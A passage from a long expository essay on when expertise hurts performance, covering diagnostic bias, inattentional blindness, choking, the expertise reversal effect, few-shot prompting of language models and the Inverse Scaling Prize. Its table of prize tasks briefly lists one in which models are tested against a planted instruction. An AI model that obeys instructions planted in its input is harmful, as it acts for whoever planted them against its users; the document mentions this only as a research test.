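The exercise protected the residents from the misleading case, but it made no clear difference when there was no such case, since the gap between 0.41 and 0.36 is within the margin of error. This is good evidence that missing knowledge leaves doctors open to bias, at least for these diseases and in written cases. It also suggests that bias and missing knowledge are not competing explanations, since the extra errors occurred only when residents both saw the misleading case and lacked the knowledge.

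These results seem to conflict with the 2010 results, in which the residents with more training were the ones misled. One possible explanation is that a year on the wards makes common diagnoses come to mind faster but teaches little about how to tell them from similar diseases. If so, experience can strengthen doctors' expectations before it improves their understanding of the evidence.

Doctors also worry about premature closure, settling on a diagnosis before gathering the information needed to reach the right one. In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) discusses an experiment in which Al Essa and colleagues gave medical students case descriptions with a distracting feature that suggested a different diagnosis, placed early, late, or not at all. Norman says the results fit premature closure but suspects that researchers may be misinterpreting data on bias. Even without the distracting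 feature, only 27% of the students' diagnoses were right, so most of their errors there must have had some other cause.

A quick diagnosis is not a sign of premature closure. In Staal and colleagues' experiment, residents spent an average of 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones, probably in part because easy cases are quicker to solve and easier to get right.

The dispute is still open. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute comparably to diagnostic failure. Reviews of real errors can't settle it because they leave out cases in which the same expectation led to the right diagnosis. Experiments include those cases, but no patient is at risk and the doctor has only a page of text. The residents in Staal and colleagues' study said that in 63% of cases they would have liked to consult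 another source, as working doctors often can.

### Radiologists and the gorilla

An expectation can also keep a professional from noticing some of the evidence. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

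Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, who all missed the gorilla and found fewer of the nodules than the radiologists did. The result is therefore not a crossover, although people often cite it as an example of expertise making people blind. If anything, the radiologists did slightly better. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, point out that only four of the 49 people noticed the gorilla, too few to show whether expertise made any difference.

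Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The difference was well within the margin of error, so experts and novices seem to share this limit.

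Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, replaced the gorilla, which is irrelevant to a radiologist's work, with a breast tumour. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed the tumour, 9.1 centimetres across. Two thirds missed it, and years of experience, which ranged from less than one to 42, did not predict who would.

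The researchers then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible abnormalities to tick, and only one missed the tumour. Radiologists had the skill to see it, so the narrow task made the first group perform well below their usual standard. But the list mentioned a breast mass, which may have been a stronger hint than a doctor would get in practice.

Some studies of this kind do find crossovers. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices whether pairs of prints matched. They hid a gorilla in the last pair, either a small one near the edge or a large one formed by thickened ridges across most of the print. Hults and colleagues describe another crossover, between anaesthesiologists and medical students who watched a video of a simulated operation. The table also includes a simulated traffic stop from Ekelund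 and colleagues' review.

| Task | Unexpected event or object | More experienced people who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching scans for nodules | Gorilla | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Monitoring an operation | Patient's head moving | 13 of 31 (42%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
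| Stopping a car | Gun on the dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Robson and Tangen attribute the fingerprint result to what analysts learn to ignore. Ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, which doesn't help identify whose finger it is, so analysts learn to disregard the thickening. They missed the large gorilla more often than novices did, but judged 93% of the prints correctly, compared with 69% for the novices. The same habit of ignoring irrelevant details probably helped them judge the prints.

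The difference disappears if only people who mentioned the gorilla unprompted count as having noticed it. The analysts were about twice the novices' age, but age alone would not explain why they did no worse with the small gorilla. Police officers, by contrast, were better than trainees at noticing the gun, which their work had taught them to look for.

Hospital records show how serious such oversights can be. Hults and colleagues mention a 15-centimetre piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years, although X-rays and scans gave doctors several chances to see it. Doctors publish cases like this because someone failed, so the cases don't show how often the same way of looking succeeds. Experiments can show this, but it is hard to test radiologists with something that is both unexpected and realistic. Nobody expects a gorilla in a scan, so missing one clearly counts as inattentional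 blindness, but doctors don't make that mistake at work. They do miss tumours, but a radiologist may half expect to find one.

### False memories in experts

Expectations can also change what experts remember. Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *The Dark Side of Expertise*, showed 40 students a list of 11 animals that are also the names of American football teams, such as lions, broncos and bears. The students who knew more about football later recalled more of the names, but they also falsely recalled more names not on the list, such as eagles and panthers. Students who knew more about football and those who knew less did equally well on a list of body parts.

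Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, found a crossover. They had 32 students read short baseball stories and then judge whether they had seen particular sentences. The 16 experts had averaged 37 correct answers out of 45 on a baseball quiz, and the 16 novices had averaged three.

The experts were better at rejecting ordinary false sentences, such as one that put a player on the wrong base, but worse at rejecting false sentences that meant the same as a real one. For example, one story said that the fielders expected a "sacrifice", and the experts were more likely to accept a version that said "bunt", a close synonym in baseball.

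The experts also remembered reading things they had only inferred. In one story, a runner scored while the fielding team was attempting a double play. A baseball fan can work out from this that the batter reached first base safely, but this was not in the story. On a scale from 1 (certain they had read it) to 7 (certain they had not), the experts gave a sentence stating that the batter was safe an average of 2.6, and the novices gave it 3.8.

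A mistake in the design produced the most informative result. The false sentence in another story said that a right-handed pitcher had come on to face a left-handed hitter, which managers usually avoid. This time the experts were better at rejecting it (4.7 against 3.4). They accepted a false sentence that fitted their expectations and rejected one that didn't, as people would if they used a prior to fill gaps in memory.

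Arkes and Freedman found the same pattern with local knowledge. Students in Ohio were more likely than students in Oregon to confuse "the river" in a story with "the Ohio River".

These experts were students who knew a lot about a sport or a place, but there is similar evidence from medicine. Arkes and Freedman describe an earlier study in which trainee therapists read a list of symptoms. Those who recognised Down's syndrome later "remembered" symptoms of it that had not been on the list. Castel and colleagues cite research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses than interns but were worse at recalling the exact information they had used. Their poorer recall matters little if only the diagnosis is needed, but it matters more if a colleague later relies on the doctor's account of the case.

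### Forecasters and long careers

Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that political experts kept their theories and discounted the evidence when events proved their predictions wrong. Bilalić and colleagues explain this in the same way as their chess results, suggesting that a favoured theory draws attention to whatever supports it.

Keeping a theory after a failed prediction is sometimes right. Suppose an analyst favours a theory by 99 to 1. The theory gives some event a 95% chance of happening, and its rival gives it 5%. If the event doesn't happen, that is 19-to-1 evidence against the theory, and the analyst should still favour it by about 5 to 1. If a second, independent prediction fails in the same way, the odds should turn to nearly 4 to 1 against it. So keeping a theory after one failure doesn't show that an expert is stubborn. Before calling a result a crossover, researchers need a long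 run of forecasts, with probabilities stated in advance, and forecasts from less expert people for comparison.

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues note that studies have found that doctors with more years in practice tend to diagnose slightly less accurately. Strong expectations could be the reason, but older doctors also trained when medical knowledge was different, and they may treat different patients. Years in practice also don't measure what a doctor knows about a particular disease. In the experiment with 62 residents, the more knowledgeable group had practised for an average of 3.5 years and the less knowledgeable group for 3.3.

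## Experiments in which skilled people do worse by thinking more

Athletes often complain that thinking about a movement ruins it. A golfer who has holed thousands of short putts might miss one in front of a crowd and blame the miss on thinking about the stroke. Psychologists use the term "choking under pressure" for performing below one's usual standard when a good performance matters most.

According to the main explanation, a beginner performs a movement as separate steps and has to attend to each one, using working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Practice joins the steps into a routine that needs little attention. Skilled pianists, for instance, can sight-read music while repeating aloud the words they hear through headphones. Pressure makes people anxious to get the movement right, so they attend to the steps again and have to start each one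 separately. This takes time and adds a chance of error at every join between steps. If a putt breaks into five steps and each of the four joins goes wrong 3% of the time, about 11% of putts will fail from these errors alone.

### Attention to technique in golf and football

Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, tested this explanation by telling golfers what to attend to, without putting them under pressure. The 21 golfers were students who had played for a school team for at least two years or had a handicap below eight. They took 20 putts in each condition at a target less than two metres away. In one condition they said "stop" when the club finished its swing. In another they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one.

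The balls stopped an average of 15.1 centimetres from the target in practice, 13.7 centimetres when the golfers listened for the tone, and 19.4 centimetres when they attended to the swing. The golfers were clearly less accurate only when they attended to the swing.

The second experiment added novices. Ten experienced footballers, with 13 years of competitive play on average, and ten novices, with about one year, dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could. All were right-footed and used only one foot on each run. To draw attention to technique, the researchers played a tone and had the players say which side of the foot had just touched the ball. To distract the players, they had them listen for the word "thorn". The table shows average times in seconds.

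| Players | Foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices | Left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced | Right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced | Left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

When players used their right foot, paying attention to technique slowed the experienced players by a second and a half, while the novices got faster. The experienced players' lead shrank from 3.4 seconds to 0.4, but they stayed ahead.

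The most convincing evidence comes from the left foot, which experienced players have practised with less. Paying attention to technique helped them with that foot, just as it helped the novices. While doing so, they were faster with their weaker foot than with their stronger one. The same people followed the instruction with both feet, so experienced players can't simply have found it more annoying or confusing than novices did.

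Each average comes from only two runs per player. Some of the novices' improvement probably came from warming up, since they were also faster when listening for a word than in practice. Comparing the two attention conditions is safer because the researchers varied their order. Novices were still about a second faster when they attended to the foot than when they listened for a word.

Beilock's group later gave the putting test to 18 novices and 18 experts. The novices putted better when attending to the swing than when listening for tones, and the experts putted better when listening for tones. In another experiment, having to strike the ball within three seconds, rather than being able to take their time, made experts more accurate and novices less accurate. *From attentional control to attentional spillover* (Beilock and Gray, 2012) again found that experts putted worst when they attended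 to the stroke.

The players in these experiments had to report details of little use to them, such as which side of the foot last touched the ball. Focusing on something useful, such as the gap between the next two cones, might not do the same harm.

### Pressure as a distraction

In a rival account, people choke under pressure because worry takes up working memory that the task needs, so they attend too little to what they are doing, not too much. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) describe evidence for both accounts, and note that support for the self-monitoring account comes mainly from practised skills that run outside awareness, such as putting.

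The distraction account fits mental arithmetic better. In experiments at Michigan State University, people solved modular arithmetic problems, in which they judged whether the difference between two numbers was evenly divisible by a third number. Pressure hurt performance only on difficult problems, which require people to hold intermediate results in mind. It did not hurt performance on difficult problems that people had solved 50 times before, probably because they could now remember the answers. Practice therefore protected people from pressure in arithmetic, whereas according to the self-monitoring account, practice makes golfers vulnerable to it.

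One golf experiment tested whether distraction or self-consciousness better explains choking. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes how Beilock and Tom Carr taught 54 people to putt in three ways. One group trained normally, another had to listen for a word among distracting recordings, and the third trained in front of a video camera. In the final test, only the group that had trained on camera putted as well as before. If distraction caused choking, practising with distractions should have helped, but only getting used to self-consciousness did. These were learners, though, and experienced golfers might respond differently.

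### Describing a stroke or a taste

Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, asked whether thinking about a stroke after it is over can do harm. They had 80 golfers practise an unfamiliar putt until each had made three in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down everything they remembered about how they had done it, while the other half rated words unrelated to golf. All of them then tried to make three in a row again.

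Among the 40 better golfers, those who had described their putting in writing needed twice as many putts as those who had not, and did no better than the weaker golfers. Among the 40 weaker golfers, writing the description made no clear difference and may have helped slightly.

Even the better golfers were not experts. They averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, where par is usually about 36.

Flegal and Anderson suggest that knowledge people can put into words competes in the brain with the knowledge that controls movement. They also consider a simpler possibility, that golfers keep attending to whatever they have just described, which would make this a delayed version of Beilock's effect. A later experiment in Paris counts against the idea that description harms only wordless knowledge. The researchers taught 80 beginners to putt, half from short distances and half from long. The long-distance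 group made more errors and so relied more on conscious rules. Description did clear harm only in this group, which should have been harmed less if the idea were right.

Psychologists call this kind of harm verbal overshadowing and first reported it for faces. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) proposed that it occurs when people can perceive much more than they can put into words. They tested 39 novices who seldom drank red wine, 43 intermediates who drank it about seven times a month but had little or no formal training, and 25 experts, most of them wine professionals.

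Each person tasted a red wine, then spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. The researchers scored them as follows:

score = rating of the original wine − average rating of the other three

A perfect score was 6, and someone who could not tell the wines apart would score about 0. On the first wine, intermediates who had described it scored lower than those who had done a crossword instead. Describing it made almost no difference to experts' scores. Novices scored higher after describing it, but the difference was just within the margin of error.

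After the crossword, the intermediates recognised the wine about as well as the experts did. But they averaged only 1.9 on a four-point quiz about wine, against 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the novices, so their palates had developed further than their vocabulary. People who described the wine recognised it better if they had higher quiz scores, while people who did the crossword recognised it better if they drank red wine more often. This suggests that describing a taste makes people rely on their words for it, which worsens recognition when their palate is better than their vocabulary.

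The harm disappeared when the participants repeated the task with a second wine, as it has in several studies of verbal overshadowing. Each condition had only about a dozen experts, so the researchers could also have missed a modest harm to experts.

The pattern has also appeared in fencing. Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, showed people short fencing videos and had half the participants describe the movements. This helped novices recognise the movements later, hurt intermediates' recognition and made no difference to experts.

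It is less certain why describing a wine doesn't impair experts' memory of it. *Wine experts' recognition of wine odors is not verbally mediated* found that experts remember wine smells better than novices do, but not because they can name the smells. Their vocabulary may therefore protect their memory less than Melcher and Schooler supposed.

If the harm is greatest at intermediate skill, the result can depend on which groups are compared. A researcher who compared novices with intermediates would conclude that skill makes description harmful, while one who compared novices with top experts might find no harm.

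### Reasons for liking a jam

The best-known evidence against deliberation in judgement is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), in which 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. According to JoVE, a journal that films experiments, experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, so there were large differences in quality to detect. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about their choice of university subject.

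Giving reasons removed most of the agreement between students' and experts' rankings of five jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. Swapping two neighbouring jams in the experts' order would give a correlation of 0.9, and random orders would average zero.

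Wilson and Schooler argue that people look for reasons that are easy to state, such as chunkiness, and then give them too much weight. In their second study, 243 students chose university courses, and analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion. So did rating every feature of every course, which made the courses seem more alike.

The students were not skilled tasters, so neither study can show that thinking harms experts. The jam study used trained tasters' opinions as the standard of good judgement. The MIT Press Reader points out that most students wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when their memory of each taste had probably faded. In an early version of the study, the students who gave their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of them.

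Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons does not by itself show harm, since the new attitude may be better informed. Later support for the jam result is mostly indirect. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) found in five experiments that deliberation made people's preferences less consistent, which is indirect evidence because people can consistently prefer a poor option.

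There is less support for a bolder claim by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, that people choose better among complicated options, such as cars or apartments, if a distraction stops them from thinking consciously about the choice. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than chance. Those who deliberated had to rely on memory after reading some 40 facts in random order. Many researchers could not reproduce the advantage of distraction. The MIT Press Reader describes a later Dutch experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, chose at once or did a distracting task first.

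### Why experts should not simply trust their gut

Chess allows a more direct test, because a computer can score moves and experts can be compared with weaker players. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players of different strengths tactical problems with a clear best move, then compared the first move each player considered with the one they finally chose. Thinking longer improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, on both easy and difficult problems.

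The experiment may overstate the benefit of thinking longer, because the first move a player mentions may not be the one they would have played if forced to move at once. But the results give no sign that thinking hurts strong players more. They also fit the smothered-mate experiment, in which the Grandmasters succeeded by looking beyond their first idea.

Thinking seems most likely to harm a practised movement when players think about the details of the movement while making it. A golfer in the middle of a stroke can't find a flaw and choose a different stroke, as a chess player can with a move before touching a piece. Beilock and colleagues themselves expect experts to benefit from thinking about plans and results, and from attending to technique during practice when they want to change it.

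Good golfers do think a great deal. *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers* reports a study in which eight highly skilled and eight moderately skilled golfers said their thoughts aloud as they played. In a practice round, the better golfers talked about planning on 76% of their putts, compared with 40% for the others, and evaluated 88% of their putts afterwards, compared with 56%. In a competition for prize money, the better golfers talked more about technical rules than they had in practice, as the self-monitoring account predicts.

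The best-supported of these findings is that attending to technique harms performance. It has recurred in several experiments, and Flegal and Anderson cite similar results from researchers outside Beilock's group, although the samples are usually small. The evidence that describing a skill or a taste does harm is weaker, because the effect can vanish on a second attempt and the experiment with beginners in Paris contradicted the usual explanation. The jam result may hold for untrained people who have to justify a taste from memory, but it is no reason for a trained taster to stop analysing.

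When thinking does harm, the remedy depends on the task. A golfer might plan the putt carefully and then strike the ball without thinking about the swing. But a chess player who similarly played the first good move that came to mind would settle for the smothered mate.

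## Guidance that helps beginners and hurts experts

Paying attention to their feet made novice footballers faster and experienced ones slower. A teacher's explanation can likewise help beginners and hinder more advanced learners, which is the expertise reversal effect in its strict sense. Prompts for language models often contain the same kinds of help as lessons, such as solved examples and step-by-step instructions, so they might also help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

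### Why an explanation can be too much

According to cognitive load theory, the effect comes from the limits of working memory. Schemas in long-term memory ease those limits by letting a person treat many items as one. A page that holds a dozen items for a beginner may therefore hold only two or three for an expert.

In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (2006), Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues gave engineering students exercises that show how this works. In one, the student wires an aquarium pump (20 ohms) and a light (40 ohms) in parallel to a 5-volt battery and has to find the total resistance. They taught a method with three steps. The first is to find the current through each device. Each gets the full 5 volts, so the currents are 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 amperes and 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 amperes. The second is to add the currents, which gives 0.375 amperes.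 The third is to divide the voltage by that total, which gives a resistance of 5 ÷ 0.375, or about 13.3 ohms.

Without these steps, a beginner has to keep the numbers and the goal in mind while trying one formula after another, which can leave no room for learning the method. But an engineer may know the shortcut of dividing the product of two parallel resistances by their sum (800 ÷ 60 = 13.3). For the engineer, the worked example only adds three steps to reconcile with the shortcut.

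Cognitive load theory separates intrinsic load, the effort that understanding the subject requires, from extraneous load, the effort that poor teaching adds. Kalyuga argues in the 2007 review that both depend on the learner as well as the material. The beginner's blind search and the expert's cross-checking are both extraneous load, but the beginner needs more guidance to reduce it and the expert needs less.

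Repetition can hurt beginners as well. *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes apprentices new to soldering who studied a diagram with an explanation. They did better on a test when they only heard the explanation than when they also saw the same words on the screen, probably because matching the two versions took effort. The expertise reversal effect extends this idea to cases where one of the versions is already in the learner's memory. In an example from the Chartered College summary, explanatory notes hindered Shakespeare experts, who could not help checking the notes against what they already knew.

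### From spoken instructions to a bare diagram

In one experiment, Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller followed the same learners as they gained experience. The learners studied a nomogram, a chart that machine operators use to find the right speed for a drill or lathe. One version had a heading for each step. Clicking a heading played a spoken explanation, such as which diagonal line to choose for bronze, while the screen highlighted the relevant part of the chart. The other version was the chart alone.

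| Stage | Experience | Result on the test that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No training yet | Much better with the spoken explanation |
| 2 | Intensive training | No significant difference |
| 3 | Further intensive training | Better with the chart alone |

The learners' difficulty ratings reversed too. They found the bare chart harder to understand at first and easier by the end.

But the researchers also changed the procedure at the third stage. The explanation now started by itself and played without a break, so learners could no longer skip the parts they knew. Both groups saw the chart for the 45 seconds the explanation lasted. Training alone made the benefit disappear, but the harm appeared only when learners had trained further and could not easily ignore the explanation. Kalyuga therefore recommends letting experienced learners turn the sound off.

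Reisslein and colleagues tested worked examples on 185 students. Some studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem, while others tried the problem first and then saw the example. A third group had "faded" examples, which left out one more step each time until the students solved the whole problem. Students in every group had 12 steps to solve themselves, so they all got the same amount of practice.

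No arrangement was best overall. Students with little prior knowledge did best with the example first, and those with more did best with the problem first. The more knowledgeable students still benefited from a lesson that contained worked examples, so this result is only about when to show an example.

### The size of the effect

In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises the results. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did worse by 0.428.

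If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support does better than about 69% of beginners with little support. The average advanced learner with strong support does better than only about 33% of advanced learners with little support. The effect of support changes sign, so this is a reversal in the strict sense. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools.

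Some findings don't fit these averages. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* calls the findings contradictory and mentions a study in which worked examples were especially good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more. Those students may have found it easier to pick out what mattered in the examples.

Part of the problem is how researchers measure prior knowledge. Reisslein and colleagues gave their students a 12-point test a week before the lesson, with six multiple-choice questions on basic ideas and six short calculations. They then divided the students into low-knowledge and high-knowledge groups, although knowledge is a continuum. If the cutoff falls between 6 and 7 points, students who score 6 and 7 go into different groups even though they probably know about the same amount, while students who score 7 and 12 go into the same group. All of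 these students were taking an introductory course, so a "high knowledge" student there could count as a beginner in a study of working electricians.

A short test also puts some students in the wrong group by luck, which makes the two groups more alike and the reversal look smaller than it is. Other errors can create a reversal that isn't there. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* compared the strongest and weakest quarters of a group of children on sums with and without pictures. On the easy sums, the effect of the pictures seemed to depend on skill. But the strongest children averaged 9.0 out of 10 with pictures and 9.5 without, so they were too close to full marks for the two formats to differ much. The paper attributes the apparent effect to this ceiling.

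The evidence that cognitive load causes the reversal is weaker than the evidence that the reversal happens. De Jong (2009) credits cognitive load theory with explaining many findings but also sets out its open questions. Researchers often measure load by asking learners how difficult a lesson was, and learners may call it difficult because they did badly. Motivation could also contribute to the reversal. Learning and the Brain suggests that support makes beginners feel competent but makes students with more expertise feel less free.

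### Worked examples in prompts

*Absurd World* (2026) tested prompts with solved examples (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot) on problems that make absurd changes to the real world. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-0528 solved every problem when given no examples, but its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on how the world was changed.

R1 started at 100%, so this test could not have shown a benefit from examples, but that does not explain why its score fell with them. Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model that the study classes as cheap, scored between 97% and 100% with examples. That was better than R1's average with examples, and at least nine points better on the version where R1 scored lowest. This is a small crossover on a test that both models nearly solved.

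The other models fit this pattern less well. The largest losses were among the models classed as expensive in the study. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one version of the problems, and Gemma 2 27B fell to 7%. But price is a poor guide to capability. Gemma 2 27B has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, which is classed as cheap. The results show that examples can do harm, but not that the harm grows steadily with capability.

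Choosing the examples more carefully does not seem to help much. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several methods of picking eight worked solutions to put before each question. Strong models usually did about as well as without examples, or worse. The paper attributes the few exceptions to chance variation. But chance could also explain small losses, so this is better evidence that examples fail to help strong models than that they hurt them.

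*TransMode-LLM* (2026) reports more benefit from examples, which improved most results when models predicted how people would travel. The researchers suggest that where examples didn't help, highly capable reasoning models may already have known enough. The study tried different numbers of examples, from one to ten, but compared only the best result with the result without examples. Even if examples made no difference, a researcher who tried all ten numbers would find that the best result beat the one without examples ten times out of eleven by luck. The comparison therefore favours examples, which makes the cases where they still didn't help more telling.

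*Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on questions about images of materials. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly helped most models but hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which were among the best performers. This is closer to the result from teaching, where guidance helps beginners and hurts experts.

Solved examples did not follow that pattern in the same study. With 16 examples, GPT-4o's score rose from 52% to 74% on one difficult set of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent and sometimes got worse as the number of examples grew, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. The study can therefore support or contradict a reversal, depending on the kind of help and the models considered.

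More recent models can still gain a lot from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used a task in which fruit names stand for places in an invented network, and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. The researchers tested three commercial models with reasoning off or set low and each answer limited to 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. A control with a shuffled sequence of fruits showed that the examples did more than help the models rule out wrong answers.

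This result contradicts the advice to leave examples out of prompts for strong models, but it fits the research on teaching, where expertise is specific to one kind of task. No model could have learned this invented network beforehand, so GPT-6.1-Terra, though a strong model, was a beginner at this task. Examples likewise correct some reasoning models' wrong guesses about what matters when predicting students' grades.

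### Why examples might harm a strong model

Researchers have suggested several reasons why extra guidance might fail or do harm. These reasons are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same drop in score, but each may need a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What goes wrong | What should remove the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | The guidance repeats what the model knows and draws weight away from the question | Removing the guidance |
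| A worse method | The model follows a method inferior to the one it would have used | Showing a better method |
| An unfamiliar format | The prompt looks unlike the text used in training | Training on prompts of that kind |

Redundancy explains why the benefit of examples disappears. If a model can already solve school maths problems, eight more solutions teach it little. But redundancy alone doesn't explain why its score should fall. Irrelevant details in the examples might lower the score by shifting the probabilities of the model's answer, but then equally long examples about something else should do similar harm.

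A worse method more naturally explains the step-by-step results. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* suggests that such instructions may conflict with how some models already reason. A model that would have used the engineer's shortcut might instead imitate a longer method and make a mistake. Other instructions about the form of an answer also matter, since on some tasks limiting its length changes whether a large or a small model scores higher. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the number and length of the examples the same and changing only the method they show.

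The best direct evidence for the format explanation comes from small models that researchers trained themselves. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), models trained on short pieces of causal chains had to join them into longer ones. Accuracy was highest with one example in the prompt and fell as the researchers added more. The researchers propose that each extra example made the prompt less like the training text. As this explanation predicts, extra examples did not lower accuracy when the test chains were about as long as the pieces used in training.

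The same could happen to a reasoning model if its developers trained it mostly on questions without examples. This might also explain Gemma's 7% in *Absurd World*, since a score that low seems more likely to come from misunderstanding the prompt than from a modest loss of reasoning ability.

Format could also explain why examples help weaker models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* concludes that examples mainly teach strong models how to set out an answer. Suppose a weak model solves 70% of the problems, but the marking program can read its answers only 80% of the time, so it scores 56%. Examples that fix the format would raise its score to 70% without improving its reasoning. A stronger model that already uses the right format would gain nothing, and might lose a little if the examples made the prompt unfamiliar. These results would look just like the expertise reversal effect, although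 neither change would be due to what the models knew about the subject.

### How far the resemblance goes

Human experiments and prompting experiments also measure different things. Learners study the guidance and then take a test without it, so their scores measure what they have learned. A model answers with the guidance still in its prompt, and its weights do not change. A few-shot prompt is therefore more like a sheet of solved problems that a student may consult during an exam than like a lesson. Experiments on lessons don't show whether an expert would do worse with such a sheet.

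A closer comparison would test people and models on both familiar and invented subjects, with the same solved problems to consult. Using several generations of one model family would also help, because R1 and Qwen2.5-72B differ in developer, training and size.

Besides the shape of the curve, people and models have one other thing in common, which is that the value of an example depends on whether it supplies something they lack. This explains why examples didn't help strong models with school maths but did help GPT-6.1-Terra with an invented network. It also predicts that guidance will stop helping on familiar tasks while it still helps on new ones.

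Cognitive load theory predicts that guidance can harm experts because human working memory has a small capacity, a limit that models do not share. When examples lower a strong model's score, an unfamiliar format or a worse method is currently a more plausible cause than an overloaded memory. The human effect is therefore a reason to retest old prompts whenever a stronger model replaces a weaker one, but not enough reason to delete the examples without testing.

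## Comparisons of smaller and larger models on the same tasks

The smothered mate made chess masters perform much worse, but weaker players never overtook them. Researchers can test whether smaller language models ever outperform larger ones by giving both the same questions. The larger models usually do better. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse.

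### The prize and its four causes

Anyone could enter by sending at least 300 questions and an argument for why the task mattered. Entrants tried their questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of one developer's models. McKenzie and colleagues received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000. They gave no larger prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

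They then sorted the 11 winning tasks by what seemed to be going wrong.

| Proposed cause | What the model does | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Repeats learned text against the prompt's instructions | Ending a quotation differently; copying a sentence with its mistake; using a redefined symbol; ignoring a planted instruction |
| Unwanted imitation | Copies a mistake that is common in human writing | A logical inference that people often get wrong |
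| Distractor task | Does an easier task that resembles the real one | Answering negated questions; rounding to significant figures; breaking a pattern; choosing new information |
| Misleading examples | Follows a false pattern in correctly solved examples | Judging a bet; algebra after repeated answers |

In the betting task, a man can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. On average he would lose $46.70 (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so he is wrong to play, even though he wins in the question. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model that learns "winners chose well" from them will get this question wrong. Larger models picked up the false pattern and scored below chance, while smaller models mostly guessed.

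### A famous quotation with a new ending

One item in the quotation task asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The options are "heavy" and "fonder". The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two options and count the more probable one as its answer, without having the model write any text.

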